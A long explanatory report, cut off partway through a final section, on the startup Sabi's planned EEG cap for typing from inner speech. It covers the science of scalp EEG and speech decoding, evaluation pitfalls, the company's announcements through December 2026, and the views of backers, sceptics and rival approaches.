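# Sabi's EEG cap for turning inner speech into text

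## EEG, inner speech and typing from brain signals

A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands or text for a computer. Most BCIs that don't require surgery use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from sensors on or near the scalp. In April 2026, Sabi, a startup in Palo Alto, California, announced an EEG beanie and baseball cap intended to type words that the wearer only thinks. People have typed with EEG since 1988, but slowly, by attending to letters that flash on a screen. That method doesn't require thinking in words, so its success is a limited precedent for Sabi.

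### What the sensors pick up

When one neuron signals to another, a small current runs through the receiving cell. EEG measures the voltage that such currents produce on the scalp. Most of it comes from pyramidal cells, neurons in the brain's outer layer (the cortex) that lie side by side, so their currents can add up. According to *The brain timewise*, tens of thousands of neighbouring neurons have to be active at the same time before a sensor outside the head detects a signal, and currents that run in opposite directions cancel. The best-known EEG spellers depend on a brain response that measures only about 8 microvolts (millionths of a volt) at the top of the head, according to *How many people are able to control a P300-based brain–computer interface (BCI)?* (Guger, Daban and colleagues, 2009).

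EEG tracks changes in brain activity from one millisecond to the next, but shows only roughly where they happen. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* puts its spatial resolution at 10 to 20 millimetres, even with many electrodes. This is partly because the skull conducts electricity poorly and weakens and blurs the signal. Muscles in the face, jaw and neck also add electrical signals to the recording.

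Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields of the same currents. The skull and scalp barely distort these fields. *Movement Related Beta-Band Modulation with OPM-MEG* cites this as an advantage over EEG, but notes that EEG is cheaper and more portable. The fields are only hundreds of femtotesla at the scalp, according to *A lightweight magnetically shielded room with active shielding*, or roughly a hundred million times weaker than the Earth's field. A typical MEG scanner is therefore a helmet of several hundred sensors, cooled with liquid helium, in a magnetically shielded room. Newer sensors work at room temperature and can sit closer to the head, but they still need the shielding.

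Implants record brain signals before they pass through the skull. Surgeons can lay electrodes on the surface of the brain, which is called electrocorticography (ECoG), or push fine needles into the cortex. A needle tip picks up activity from a sphere of 0.5 to 3 millimetres around it and, with fast enough sampling, can register individual neurons, according to *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*. An EEG sensor on the scalp above the same spot records a mix of all the activity within a centimetre or two.

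### Kinds of silent speech

Suppose someone wants to send the message "I will be ten minutes late". In inner speech (also called imagined speech), she says the sentence in her mind without intending to move her mouth. In attempted speech, she tries to say it aloud, though a paralysed person may do this without producing any sound. In mouthed speech, her lips, tongue and jaw form the words silently. In silent reading, she reads the sentence already written in front of her and may or may not hear it in her head. She can also intend to press the "I" key, then the space bar, and so on, which involves planning movements of her fingers, not her mouth.

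Mouthing a sentence produces strong electrical activity in the face and throat, and sensors placed there can recognise words without any brain signal. In 2009 D'Zmura, Deng and colleagues, in *Toward EEG Sensing of Imagined Speech*, called this the most successful method yet for recognising speech without sound.

Inner speech and attempted speech are harder to separate by brain activity. The most direct comparison is *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025), a study of four people with paralysis who had needle implants in the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The participants attempted to say, mimed, imagined, heard and silently read the same seven short words. In three of the four, a decoder using signals from implants in one small speech area identified the words more often than chance in every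 condition. The patterns for a given word were similar across conditions, but weaker in inner speech than in attempted speech. For one woman, the decoder identified 97.9% of the words she attempted aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying. Kunz and colleagues also found a separate component of the activity that indicated whether a person was trying to speak.

So these activities overlap, and a decoder the team trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on inner speech. With another participant's implants, decoding was 92.1% accurate for words she only heard, compared with 80.0% for words she attempted to say. If hearing and reading produce activity in the same area as speaking, a decoder may identify the right word even when the person didn't intend to say it. That matters for any test in which a volunteer can still see the sentence while thinking it.

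Planned hand movements differ more from inner speech. In one task, the same woman who scored 72.6% on imagined words saw an arrow, waited, and then moved a joystick in that direction. The researchers found no usable sign of the direction in her speech area. They did find one when she had to remember three arrows in a row, and it grew stronger when they asked her to memorise the arrows in words. She had presumably been repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The planned movement alone produced no detectable signal there, which is a good reason not to treat a system that detects intended key presses as one that reads inner speech.

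All these findings come from needle electrodes inside the cortex. The same differences are present at the scalp, but the signal there is much fainter and more mixed. Decoding one kind of silent speech also does not show that another kind can be decoded.

### From recording to text

A decoder is a model that maps recorded signals to words, letters or other labels. It starts with the voltages from each sensor, filtered to remove interference such as mains hum, and reduces them to features, a smaller set of numbers that should carry the useful information. Kunz and colleagues, who used implants, counted how often the voltage at each electrode crossed a threshold in slices of 10 or 20 milliseconds. In EEG, the features may be the voltages themselves or the strength of a brain rhythm. A classifier or neural network compares the features with patterns it has learned and scores the possible labels.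 In sentence decoders, the labels are often phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, and a language model then searches for a likely sequence of words that fits them.

Most decoders also need calibration. The user produces known words or letters while the system records, and the system then adjusts to that person or that day.

Chance level is the accuracy that guessing would reach. With five equally likely words it is 20%, so a decoder that gets 30 of 100 right does slightly better than guessing. If "yes" is the answer in 70 of 100 trials, a program that always prints "yes" scores 70% without any brain signal, so a decoder has to beat 70%. Guessing can also score well above chance in a short test. In 20 trials with five words, it gets 7 or more right about 9% of the time. Kunz and colleagues counted a result as above chance only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above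 14.3%, the chance level for seven words.

For whole sentences, researchers use error rates. The word error rate is the number of word corrections (replacements, insertions and deletions) needed to repair the output, divided by the number of words in the true text. If the true sentence is "I will be ten minutes late" and the output is "I will be tin minutes", the repair takes one replacement and one insertion, so the word error rate is 2/6, or 33%. The character error rate applies the same formula to letters and spaces. The true sentence has 26 characters, and the repair changes one letter and adds five characters (a space and "late"), so the rate is 6/26, or 23%.

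Neither error rate measures whether the decoded text keeps the intended meaning. If "I will be ten minutes late" is decoded as "I will be ten minutes early", the word error rate is only 17%. Error rates also have no obvious chance level, because a language model can get some common words right without any brain data.

### Spelling by flashes

EEG typing works best when the computer presents the letters and the user only has to notice the one she wants. The usual signal is the P300, a positive swing in voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare event she was watching for. Farwell and Donchin built the first P300 speller, described in *Talking off the top of your head* (1988), and estimated its speed at 2.3 characters a minute.

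Guger and colleagues tested a later version on a large group. The screen shows the alphabet and ten digits in a six-by-six grid. To type W, the user looks at the W and silently counts how often it lights up. The computer flashes one row or column at a time, in random order, for 100 milliseconds, with a 60-millisecond gap before the next. Twelve flashes cover the grid, and only two include the W, one for its row and one for its column. Those two are the rare events, and each should set off a P300.

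After every flash, the computer stores 800 milliseconds of EEG from eight electrodes, or about 400 numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight learned during calibration and adds the results to get a score for how much the response looks like a P300. One flash is not enough because the brain's ongoing activity easily hides an 8-microvolt response, so the computer goes through the grid 15 times. Averaging the 15 repeats shrinks the random background by a factor of nearly four (the square root of 15), while the P300 stays the same size. The chosen letter is where the best-scoring row and column cross. Each letter takes 12 × 15 flashes of 0.16 seconds, or 28.8 seconds.

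It is slow, but it works for most people. After five minutes of calibration on the word WATER, 81 volunteers tried to spell LUCAS with this version. All five letters were correct for 72.8% of them, and at least four for 88.9%. The odds of guessing correctly are 1 in 36 for each letter and about 1 in 60 million for the whole word. The volunteers were healthy, and most of the recordings took place at g.tec, an Austrian company that makes EEG equipment, so the results may not carry over to paralysed patients.

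g.tec brought out a home version, the intendiX speller, in 2009, and described it in *intendiX-SOCI* (2012) as the first commercially available BCI for home use. In a leaflet, *User-Ready Brain-Computer Interface Applications* (2012), the company promised 3 to 10 characters a minute at the first trial. With the flash timing of the 2009 experiment, ten characters a minute would leave time for about three rounds per letter instead of 15.

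*Brain–Computer Interface Spellers*, a 2018 review by Rezeika, Benda and colleagues, describes other spellers in which every key flickers at its own rate. The visual part of the brain responds at the rate of whichever key the user looks at. Users steer another kind of speller by imagining hand or foot movements. These spellers are closer to inner speech, in that the user has to generate the signal from within, and they are harder to operate. Guger and colleagues cite for comparison an earlier experiment with 99 people, in which the system could tell imagined left-hand from right-hand movements with an accuracy of 80% or more for only 19% of them. Guessing gives 50%. That experiment used fewer electrodes, so the comparison is not quite fair.

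A flash speller has two advantages over a decoder of inner speech. The time of each flash is known to the millisecond, which shows where in the recording to look, and the speller has to choose among only six rows and six columns. A decoder of inner speech has no marker for when a thought word begins, and it may have to choose among many thousands of words.

### Early research on imagined speech

The idea of sending language by EEG is older than the P300 speller. D'Zmura and colleagues trace it to Edmond Dewan, who reported in 1967 that he and several others had sent letters in Morse code by deliberately raising and lowering their alpha waves, a slow brain rhythm. In 1997, Patrick Suppes and colleagues reported that EEG carried some information about imagined words.

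In August 2008, the US Army Research Office awarded a larger grant, of $4 million, to a team from the University of California, Irvine, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland. UC Irvine's *Mind over mouth* names the Army office as the funder, though some later accounts credit DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The confusion probably arose because DARPA planned a similar $4 million programme, Silent Talk, a year later. According to Warwick's *Meet DARPA's Triple-Target Terminator* (2009), the programme's first goal was to find EEG patterns for 100 words that soldiers often use.

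The Army's programme manager, Elmar Schmeisser, expected the work to take 15 or 20 years. He told Miles that each user would need an individually adapted system and have to "learn to think clearly and loudly" (*Army explores fringe science, looks to communicate through brain waves*, 2008).

The Irvine team's first results seemed encouraging. D'Zmura and colleagues asked four volunteers to imagine the syllable "ba" or "ku" in one of three rhythms, giving six conditions and a chance level of 17%. For each trial, they tracked how the strength of a brain rhythm changed over time at each electrode, compared the curve with a template for each condition, and chose the best match. Using the beta rhythm (13 to 18 cycles a second), they classified between 62% and 87% of trials correctly, depending on the person. They had excluded the 18 electrodes most exposed to muscle activity, and the most informative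 of the rest were near the top of the head, which suggests that the signal came from the brain.

It is less clear how much of this was speech. A decoder that recognised the rhythm perfectly and guessed between the two syllables would score 50%. The team also built its templates by averaging across trials, and the paper mentions no separate trials for testing. If the team tested on the same recordings, the scores are too high.

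Schalk, who led a sister project at Albany Medical College with money from the same Army programme, concluded that EEG was relatively ineffective for imagined speech and for the details of planned hand movements. According to his final report, *A Brain-Based Communication and Orientation System* (2014), the team collected EEG from 16 people in five studies of imagined speech. By 2010 it had found electrodes on the surface of the brain "much more effective", and in 2011 it went back to them. Schalk gave no accuracy figures for the comparison.

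## What Sabi has announced and what it has shown

Rahul Chhabra, Sabi's chief executive, and Atmadeep Banerjee, its chief technology officer, founded the company and kept it out of public view until April 2026. Over the next eight months, Sabi described a hat that transcribes inner speech, a model that helps predict a typist's keystrokes, and a program that answers questions about brain recordings. As far as is publicly known, the hat had not gone on sale by early December.

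### The April launch

In April, Sabi described a beanie that would let wearers think the words they want to write and have them appear on a connected device. The beanie was to arrive by the end of 2026 and a baseball cap later, according to New Atlas' *This mind-reading beanie could make keyboards obsolete*.

Sabi has announced 70,000 to 100,000 EEG sensors for the cap. Digitec's *This cap is designed to turn thoughts into text* points out that ordinary systems have a few dozen to a few hundred. How much the extra sensors would add is an open question. Deep Tech Week's *Sabi*, a company profile for an event in May, lists each sensor's footprint as 1 millimetre. Sabi designs the chips that run the sensors.

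The other half of the product is what Sabi calls its Brain Foundation Model. Brain foundation models are large models trained on recordings from many people and then adapted to new users or tasks. Sabi needs such a model because different people produce different signals when they think the same sentence. According to Digitec, the company trained its model on around 100,000 hours of recordings from around 100 volunteers. That averages about 1,000 hours per person, or 125 eight-hour days in a sensor cap.

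*Silicon Valley Startup Debuts Brain-Reading Wearable Beanie* (Jungco, 2026) summarises the method on Sabi's website as a combination of custom sensors, large-scale data collection, and AI models that map brain signals to intended speech. New Atlas adds that the system encrypts the data before sending it to the cloud, so at least part of the processing presumably happens on remote servers.

Sabi promised that the hat would transcribe only language that the wearer thinks deliberately, not stray thoughts, and that it would work without daily recalibration. The second promise doesn't rule out a long calibration session at the start, or even every week. It is unclear how the hat would distinguish a sentence the wearer wants transcribed from one she is only considering. Kunz and colleagues found a signal that might help with this, but they used electrodes implanted in the motor cortex.

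Sabi expected a speed of about 30 words a minute at launch, and more as wearers got used to the hat and the system adapted to their individual patterns. At the usual five characters per word, that is 150 characters a minute, at least 15 times what g.tec promised for its home speller, and Sabi would have to reach it using a signal that is harder to detect.

Neither Digitec nor New Atlas gives an error rate for the figure of 30 words per minute. If the cap got every third word wrong, the wearer would have to correct ten words a minute and would need a way to do so.

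Thirty words a minute was a forecast, but some of the coverage reads as if the hat could already type at that speed. A New Atlas picture caption states that the beanie "can turn your thoughts into typed text". Wilkins, however, noted in *Startup Says It’s Invented a Beanie That Reads Your Mind* that Sabi had not yet shared any evidence that the product worked as advertised. ChannelNews' *‘Mind-Reading’ Hat Can To Turn Thoughts Into Text, Claims Startup* also reported that there had been no independent tests or peer review.

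### Limited vocabulary or continuous speech

Experiments on imagined speech have used small sets of words, but Sabi has not said that its hat will have a similarly small vocabulary.

New Atlas, however, reported that the hat can pick up continuous speech, while conventional EEG devices recognise a finite set of commands. It qualified the claim with "said to be" and did not name a source or describe a test.

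The company's own wording is less specific. Sabi's *Lead Electrical Engineer* (2026), a job listing from May, describes the product as "a noninvasive wearable that turns thought into text". The same phrase opens five other listings from May and June, and none of the six mentions a vocabulary size or continuous speech. It therefore seems that Sabi is aiming for free text and has not published how many words its decoder can tell apart.

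By October, according to Bipsiq's *Sabi Raises $50 Million in Seed Funding Led by Khosla Ventures* (2026), Sabi was working both on turning imagined speech into text and on letting users give commands to AI assistants through "trained mental signals". The second is probably much easier. A user could practise two or three mental acts that look as different as possible in EEG, such as imagined hand and foot movements, and the software could assign a command to each, as some spellers already do. A real demonstration of someone opening an app by thought might therefore be no evidence that the hat can transcribe a sentence.

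### The beanie in Sabi's job listings

The most detailed public description of the device comes from the jobs that Sabi advertised through Ascend, one of its investors. On 8 May the company was looking for its first electrical engineer, who would take the electrical design from circuit diagram to mass production, and for people to lead work on firmware, cameras, product design and reliability. *Lead Reliability Engineer* (2026) describes the job of Sabi's first reliability engineer, who would plan the durability and skin-contact tests and obtain the approvals that electronics need in the United States and Europe. Together, the new hires were to get the product out by the end of the year, less than eight months later.

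Sabi may still have had a working prototype in May, since it had a head of hardware and uses outside manufacturers for much of the building. But most of the work of turning a laboratory prototype into a hat that people can wash, drop and charge overnight evidently lay ahead.

The job listings also describe many features besides EEG. Sabi's *Lead Product Designer* (2026) describes the first beanie as having several cameras, several microphones, open-ear speakers and a battery along with the EEG sensors. The cameras sit around the head and cover nearly 360 degrees, according to Sabi's *Lead Camera Engineer* (2026). In June, the company advertised for someone to work on the remaining sensors, mainly an optical heart-rate monitor, but also sensors for motion, body temperature, humidity and light. That listing, Sabi's *Lead Sensors Engineer* (2026), describes the first product as a beanie that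 "measures the wearer's physiology and surroundings" and supplies signals to an AI assistant.

Sabi calls the device an "AI companion wearable" and says it is "not another productivity tool", which is an odd way to describe a replacement for the keyboard. Sabi could sell a beanie with cameras, microphones, speakers and a heart-rate sensor as an AI assistant even if its EEG never produced a usable sentence, so a launch would not by itself show that typing by thought works.

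Sabi's *Lead Firmware Engineer* (2026) includes the task of aligning the EEG, audio and camera data in time, so that the company can compare them later. Sabi could use the audio and video to label the EEG with what the wearer saw, heard or said at each moment. The recordings could also provide context for predicting text. For example, an assistant with audio of someone asking "When will you be here?" can make a good guess at the reply. A fair test of typing from EEG would have to exclude that context.

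The firmware also has to detect a wake word, a spoken phrase that activates an assistant. Sabi's *Lead Audio Engineer* lists wake-word detection among the first device's functions too. So the beanie would accept at least some spoken input, despite the promise of silent use.

In the same firmware plan, the EEG processor sends its data over Bluetooth Low Energy, which carries at most about 2 megabits a second. If each sensor took 250 readings a second at 16 bits per reading, 100,000 sensors would produce 400 megabits a second. The hat would have to combine or discard nearly all of that before sending it. Sabi gives no sensor count in any of the six listings, only the term "high-density".

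Sabi's announcements contain one claim about present performance, that the company decodes neural signals "with a fidelity once reserved for implants". This is the boldest statement Sabi makes in its own words, but it gives no task, accuracy figure or comparison. Accuracy with implants varies widely between people and tasks, as it did in the study by Kunz and colleagues, so the strength of the claim depends heavily on which implants and which task Sabi means.

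### October: money, a new cap and keystrokes

In October Sabi announced $50 million in seed funding led by Khosla Ventures. The other investors were Accel, Initialized Capital, DST Global, Collaborative Fund, Ascend and Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer of OpenAI. According to Bipsiq, Sabi will use the money to collect more brain recordings, finish its custom chip, make early devices and hire staff.

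The hardware had changed since the spring. The first product was now the baseball cap, with sensors meant to read through hair without touching the scalp. In April, Digitec had described sensors that sit directly on the scalp, and in May the product designer's duties still included the pressure of the electrodes against the skin. Sensors that work through hair would make an ordinary cap far more comfortable, but they are harder to build because they must detect a signal of a few microvolts across a gap that changes whenever the cap moves.

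Sabi said that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, had made its EEG chip for this purpose. Some of the new funding is for completing the chip, so TSMC has presumably made only an early version.

The company also said it had a model that helps predict a typist's next three to four keystrokes. Someone who types 40 words a minute presses a little over three keys a second, so that is about one second of typing. This task differs from the one Sabi set itself in April, because a typist plans finger movements and need not say the words in her head.

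The text a person has already typed also helps predict what comes next. After "I will be ten min", for example, a phone keyboard can supply the next four letters without any brain signal. The EEG's value therefore depends on how many more keystrokes the model gets right with EEG data than with the text alone.

Chhabra extended the idea in an essay the same month, presenting decoded intentions as prompts for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Suppose again that someone is running late. In the April version, she thinks "I will be ten minutes late", and the hat has to recover six words in order. If an intention can serve as a prompt, the system may only have to detect that she wants to tell her friend about the delay, and the agent writes the message. This requires much less information from the EEG, but the agent has to guess more. If the message says twenty minutes instead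 of ten, it is hard to know whether the decoder or the agent made the mistake.

### BrainLLM

In early December Sabi launched BrainLLM, which answers questions about EEG recordings from six people. It infers the concepts in a person's thoughts rather than the words themselves. For a recording of someone thinking about being late, a correct answer might be "time" or "travel".

BrainLLM is even further from the April hat, because its users ask about existing recordings of other people instead of trying a cap themselves. Six people are also too few to show how well the system would work on someone new. Concepts are easy to match, because a broad enough answer fits many recordings. A convincing test would have to compare BrainLLM's answers with those it gives when the recordings are swapped or missing.

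Looking for concepts may still be sensible. Even if the scalp signal is too blurred to separate "ten" from "tin", it may differ between someone thinking about food and someone thinking about a journey, and an AI agent could make use of that difference. But it would not let the wearer write exact text. Sabi has not said that it is giving up on transcription, and in October it still listed imagined speech among its capabilities in development. But its newer announcements concern outputs that are easier to produce than exact words, and it has not reported reaching its original goal.

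### Availability in early December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Sabi had shipped a device or set a price, or that anyone outside the company had tried one and published the result. Digitec and New Atlas noted in April that the price was unknown. In October, according to Bipsiq, Sabi was preparing devices for people on its early-access waiting list and planned to show early versions of its "proposed interactions" at CES 2027, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas in January.

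That timetable fits badly with a launch by the end of 2026. Sabi could still send some caps to people on the waiting list in December, but a company about to sell a finished typing device would not normally plan to show early versions a month later.

The table sorts the main claims into targets, which Sabi intends to achieve, and company statements, which Sabi says are already true. None of these claims comes with a published measurement, meaning a result with a described method that outsiders could check.

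| Claim | Date (2026) | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Beanie on the market by the end of the year | April to June | Target |
| About 30 words a minute in the first version | April | Target |
| No daily recalibration | April | Target |
| Continuous speech, not a fixed set of commands | April | Company statement at most; New Atlas names no source |
| 70,000 to 100,000 sensors in the hat | April | Company statement about the design |
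| About 100,000 hours of recordings from about 100 people | April | Company statement |
| Decoding "with a fidelity once reserved for implants" | May | Company statement |
| $50 million in seed funding | October | Company statement |
| Custom EEG chip made by TSMC | October | Company statement; completing the chip is a target |
| Sensors that read through hair without touching the scalp | October | Target |
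| A model that helps predict the next three to four keystrokes | October | Company statement |
| Commands through trained mental signals | October | Target |
| Demonstrations at CES 2027 | October | Target |
| BrainLLM infers concepts from six people's EEG | December | Company statement |

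## Three views of whether a cap can type from thought

Sabi and its investors believe that enough sensors and recordings will let a cap transcribe inner speech from scalp EEG. Sceptics doubt that the scalp signal contains the words at all, and want to see measurements. Other engineers and companies also want silent text entry but expect to achieve it with implants, magnetic recordings or signals from the speech muscles.

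### Sabi and its backers

The public statements of Sabi and its investors amount to an argument with four premises:

1. Inner speech produces electrical activity that reaches the scalp.
2. Tens of thousands of sensors can recover enough of that activity to tell words apart, even if a few hundred can't.
3. With enough recordings, one model can learn what people's inner speech has in common and so work for almost anyone.
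4. A billion people will not have brain surgery in order to use a computer, so only a device worn outside the head can reach them.

Premises 1 to 3 are about whether the cap can work, and the second and third each depend on the one before. If a signal never reaches the scalp, extra sensors can't recover it, and a model can't learn words that the sensors missed, however many recordings it is trained on. Premise 4 is about why EEG is worth using when implants record a much better signal.

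Some trace of inner speech very probably reaches the scalp. Kunz and colleagues found signals of inner speech in the motor cortex, and EEG picks up activity in the cortex. Jacobs, in *Typing with your brain*, says researchers have decoded limited forms of imagined speech from EEG. Sabi may not need pure inner speech. The Blaze's *Anti-Trump Indian investor wants you to use this hat* quotes Sabi's website as promising a device that "understands your thoughts and what you attempt to speak". Attempted speech gave a stronger signal than inner speech in Kunz and colleagues' implant study, so a wearer who tried to speak while keeping her mouth still might also give the cap a stronger signal.

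Chhabra argues in Jacobs' article that dense sensing "pinpoints exactly what and where neural activity is happening" and so gives Sabi more reliable data to decode. Two neighbouring sensors record slightly different mixtures of brain activity, and software can use the differences to estimate where the activity came from. More sensors can also reduce noise. If each sensor's noise were independent, averaging 1,000 sensors would reduce it by a factor of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and Sabi's hat is supposed to have roughly 1,000 times as many sensors as an ordinary 100-sensor cap. Boing Boing's *A Silicon Valley startup wants to sell you a brain-reading beanie* calls this a bet on "brute force".

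Sabi applies the same approach to data. Jacobs notes that brain signals for language differ between people and also shift within one person with fatigue, attention and context. A decoder trained on only a few hours of data from one volunteer can't identify which of these differences matter, but a model trained on many people, in many states of mind, might learn to ignore the ones that don't. Dictation software is an encouraging precedent, since early programs had to be trained on each speaker's voice and current ones work for new speakers with many accents.

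Some research also supports the idea. *Scaling Law in Neural Data* (2024) applies a scaling law, a regular improvement in performance as the amount of data grows, to speech decoding with 175 hours of EEG. Sabi says it has over 500 times as much. According to New Atlas, the company describes its collection as the world's largest dataset for neural decoding. Bipsiq reports that the recordings are labelled, which presumably means that each comes with a note of the words or the task.

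Another startup, Conduit, is also collecting brain data on a large scale, but from many more people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*, Conduit recorded about 10,000 hours from "thousands of unique individuals" in six months, to train models that decode the meaning of a thought. That is at most a few hours per person, compared with around 1,000 hours per person for Sabi. Sabi's model should learn its volunteers' brain signals very well, but Conduit's will have learned from a much wider variety of brains, which may matter more for a product that people outside the training data will wear.

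Vinod Khosla, whose firm led Sabi's October funding round, calls talking to a computer by thinking "the biggest and baddest application of BCI". If a billion people are to use a BCI every day, he says, "it can't be invasive". An office worker with a working keyboard is not going to have brain surgery to replace it. A cap could therefore be much less accurate than an implant and still find far more users. Khosla has a financial interest in Sabi, but his argument is strong. It rules out surgery for the mass market, but it doesn't show that EEG is the right signal for a wearable device.

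### The sceptics

The sceptics' most basic objection is that EEG carries too little information about inner speech. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* reports that EEG can show overall states such as alertness, focus, tiredness and anxiety, which affect large parts of the brain for minutes at a time. The difference between thinking "ten" and thinking "tin" probably lies in much smaller groups of neurons and lasts a fraction of a second. If that difference disappears before the signal reaches the scalp, even 100,000 sensors cannot recover it.

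Schalk, the neuroscientist in the US Army's imagined-speech programme, came to a similar view. Boing Boing makes the broader claim that readings from outside the head have never been sharp enough to catch continuous inner speech. Consumer devices also have to be comfortable, and Scientific American points out that companies build them to be stylish or unobtrusive rather than to make the best possible recording.

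Backers can partly answer this last point. Ramses Alcaide, chief executive of the neurotechnology company Neurable, told Scientific American that AI has helped turn noisy signals from imperfect recording systems into reliable data. Companies already sell headsets that score focus or tiredness, but such a score requires far less information than a sentence.

Sceptics also distrust the successes reported so far. Jeffrey Mark Siskind, a professor at Purdue University, led work on a widely used set of EEG recordings from people looking at pictures. He told Lab Manager that "the dataset itself was contaminated", and his team concluded that much of the earlier work on decoding thoughts from EEG may be invalid. In a contaminated dataset, a decoder can get the right answer from something other than the brain's response. Suppose a volunteer sees all the dog pictures in the first ten minutes and all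 the cat pictures in the next ten. Her EEG drifts as she tires and the sensors dry out, so a decoder can separate dogs from cats by telling early recordings from late ones.

Siskind was criticising research on pictures, but an experiment on imagined words can go wrong in the same way. Wilkins cites a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* that called the efficacy of EEG-to-text models "unclear due to limitations in evaluation methodologies". He takes this to mean that the field's early promise probably came from models memorising patterns rather than decoding brain waves. This weakens the case for the cap, because the earlier results are the main reason to think a decoder can find words in EEG at all.

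Sabi could answer much of this by publishing accuracy figures, but it has not released any. Startups often have commercial reasons for keeping results private, so the lack of figures is not evidence that the cap fails. Without them, though, outsiders have no reason to prefer Sabi's forecast to the record of the field. Wilkins takes this milder position. He says that until people can see the product, it is "anyone's guess" whether it reads minds, but he does not argue that the cap is impossible.

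Jacobs, Wilkins and Jungco quote only one outside specialist about Sabi, the independent neurotechnology consultant JoJo Platt. Her concern is whether ordinary people could use the cap. She says consumer devices have to be ready to use out of the box: "They're going to have to conform to me rather than me conforming to it." Many existing BCIs need calibration before every session. Researchers can put up with that, and perhaps so can patients who have no other way to communicate, but someone who just wants to answer a text message will use her phone instead.

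Sabi accepts part of this demand, since it promises no daily recalibration, but it also expects typing to improve with use. That should satisfy Platt if the software adapts to the wearer, but the cap fails her test if the wearer has to learn to think in a way the software can decode, even if it eventually types well. The "trained mental signals" that Sabi mentioned in October sound more like something the wearer has to learn.

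### Those who would use another signal

Guy Wilson's doubts about speech decoding without surgery go back to 2019, when he was a graduate student in a laboratory that worked on brain implants. A fellow student named Tyler suggested the idea, and Wilson (2026) recalls in *Chasing silent speech* that it sounded far-fetched. Tyler was interested because he had developed carpal tunnel syndrome from typing, switched to dictation, and then injured his voice. The two went on to found Tacit, which is developing headphones for silent speech. They worked for four years with face patches that record muscle activity (EMG), then switched to radio sensing, and neither method reads brain activity.

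Wilson argues that the demand for such a device is new. Speech recognition is now good enough to replace much typing, AI assistants give people more reason to talk to their computers, and talking aloud is a nuisance in an office or on a train. This demand would help Sabi too, since Wilson and Sabi disagree only about where to put the sensors.

AlterEgo, a Boston startup with roots at the MIT Media Lab, also works with muscles. Quittner reports in *'Near Telepathic' Wearable Lets You Communicate Silently With Devices* that its device detects faint signals in the face and throat when a person verbalises words internally. An MIT Media Lab Q&A page defines this silent speaking as a conscious effort to say a word, with subtle movements of the speech organs but no voice. Supporters can claim as advantages that the signal comes from muscles close to the sensors, with no skull in between, and that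 the wearer decides what to send by silently saying it. Sabi would have to detect that decision in the EEG.

A muscle sensor is of little use to people whose speech muscles no longer respond, and the case for an implant is much stronger for them. Wilson traces implants' progress from about 40 characters a minute with a cursor in 2017 to about 62 words a minute with attempted speech in 2023, roughly twice the speed Sabi hopes for at launch. The next step is to spare users the effort of trying to speak. NINDS, the US government's institute for neurological research, says decoding inner speech could make communication easier for people with paralysis. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, is also working on this. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that the company's system speaks in the patient's voice from before the illness, but that peer-reviewed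 data are still pending.

People who work on implants can be cautious about them too. When asked about decoding private thoughts with implants, Erin Kunz, who led the inner-speech study, said "we are not anywhere near that" in Stanford's *Could brain implants read our thoughts?* She meant thoughts in general, which are harder to decode than a sentence someone deliberately says in her head.

Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) presents Brain2Qwerty, a system that uses magnetic recordings of the brain (MEG), as a new path to communication without surgery. *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which the system had an average character error rate of 29%. The system decodes sentences that people type on a keyboard, not inner speech, and its scanner is not portable.

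Other companies are looking for a better signal than EEG that a wearable device can still read. Bridge Neurotech raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound and will license chips from Butterfly Network, according to *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026). Ultrasound usually shows brain activity through changes in blood flow, which take seconds. That delay could be a problem for typing word by word.

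Khosla's argument about a billion users counts against implants, and today's magnetic scanners are just as unsuitable for daily use because of their size. His argument doesn't apply to headphones, though. If Tacit or AlterEgo can let people type silently with a small mouth movement, Sabi will have to persuade healthy customers that keeping the mouth completely still is worth a weaker signal.

### The disputed questions

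1. Is inner speech readable in scalp EEG? Everyone agrees that the brain is active during inner speech. The dispute is over whether the differences between words survive the passage through the skull. If they don't, no cap can transcribe thought from EEG, however well Sabi builds it.

2. Do more sensors help? Chhabra expects dense sensing to separate sources of activity that ordinary caps blur together. That depends on how much neighbouring sensors differ in what they record. If they mostly pick up the same mixture and the same noise, the gain will be far smaller than the factor of 32 for independent noise.

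3. Do more recordings help? A larger dataset could teach a model what brains have in common, as long as they have enough in common when people think the same word. It is also unclear whether a model for strangers needs more hours or more people.

4. Do the reported successes measure brain reading? A decoder can also get words right through a flaw in the experiment, a language model's guesses, or muscle activity that reaches the EEG sensors. AlterEgo's method makes the last of these awkward for Sabi. If saying words silently activates the face and throat, a cap could type correctly and still owe part of its success to muscles. A customer might not care, but it would undermine the claim that the cap reads inner speech.

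5. Does another signal do the job better? The answer may depend on the user. Someone who can neither speak nor move may accept surgery for a reliable implant, while an office worker will compare the cap with her keyboard, with dictation, and with headphones that respond to silent mouthing.

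## Whether inner speech can be read from scalp EEG

The largest direct test so far, *Towards decoding inner speech from EEG and MEG* (Csaky, van Es and colleagues, 2025), recorded a few people at Oxford as they repeatedly read or thought the same five words. When someone silently read a word, the decoders identified it in 30 to 40% of trials, compared with 20% for guessing. When the person only thought the word, the decoders did little better than guessing.

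Other teams have reported higher scores for inner speech, some above 80%. These scores depend heavily on what the volunteers could see while thinking and on how the researchers chose which score to report.

### Five words, thought thousands of times

Csaky's doctoral thesis, *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2023), describes the Oxford experiment. He chose words that a patient might need: help, hungry, tired, pain and thirsty. A volunteer silently read one of them on a screen, then saw four crosses, one second apart, and said the word in his mind at each cross. After up to two such rounds, the volunteer picked a different word, said it in his mind at four more crosses, and pressed a button to report his choice.

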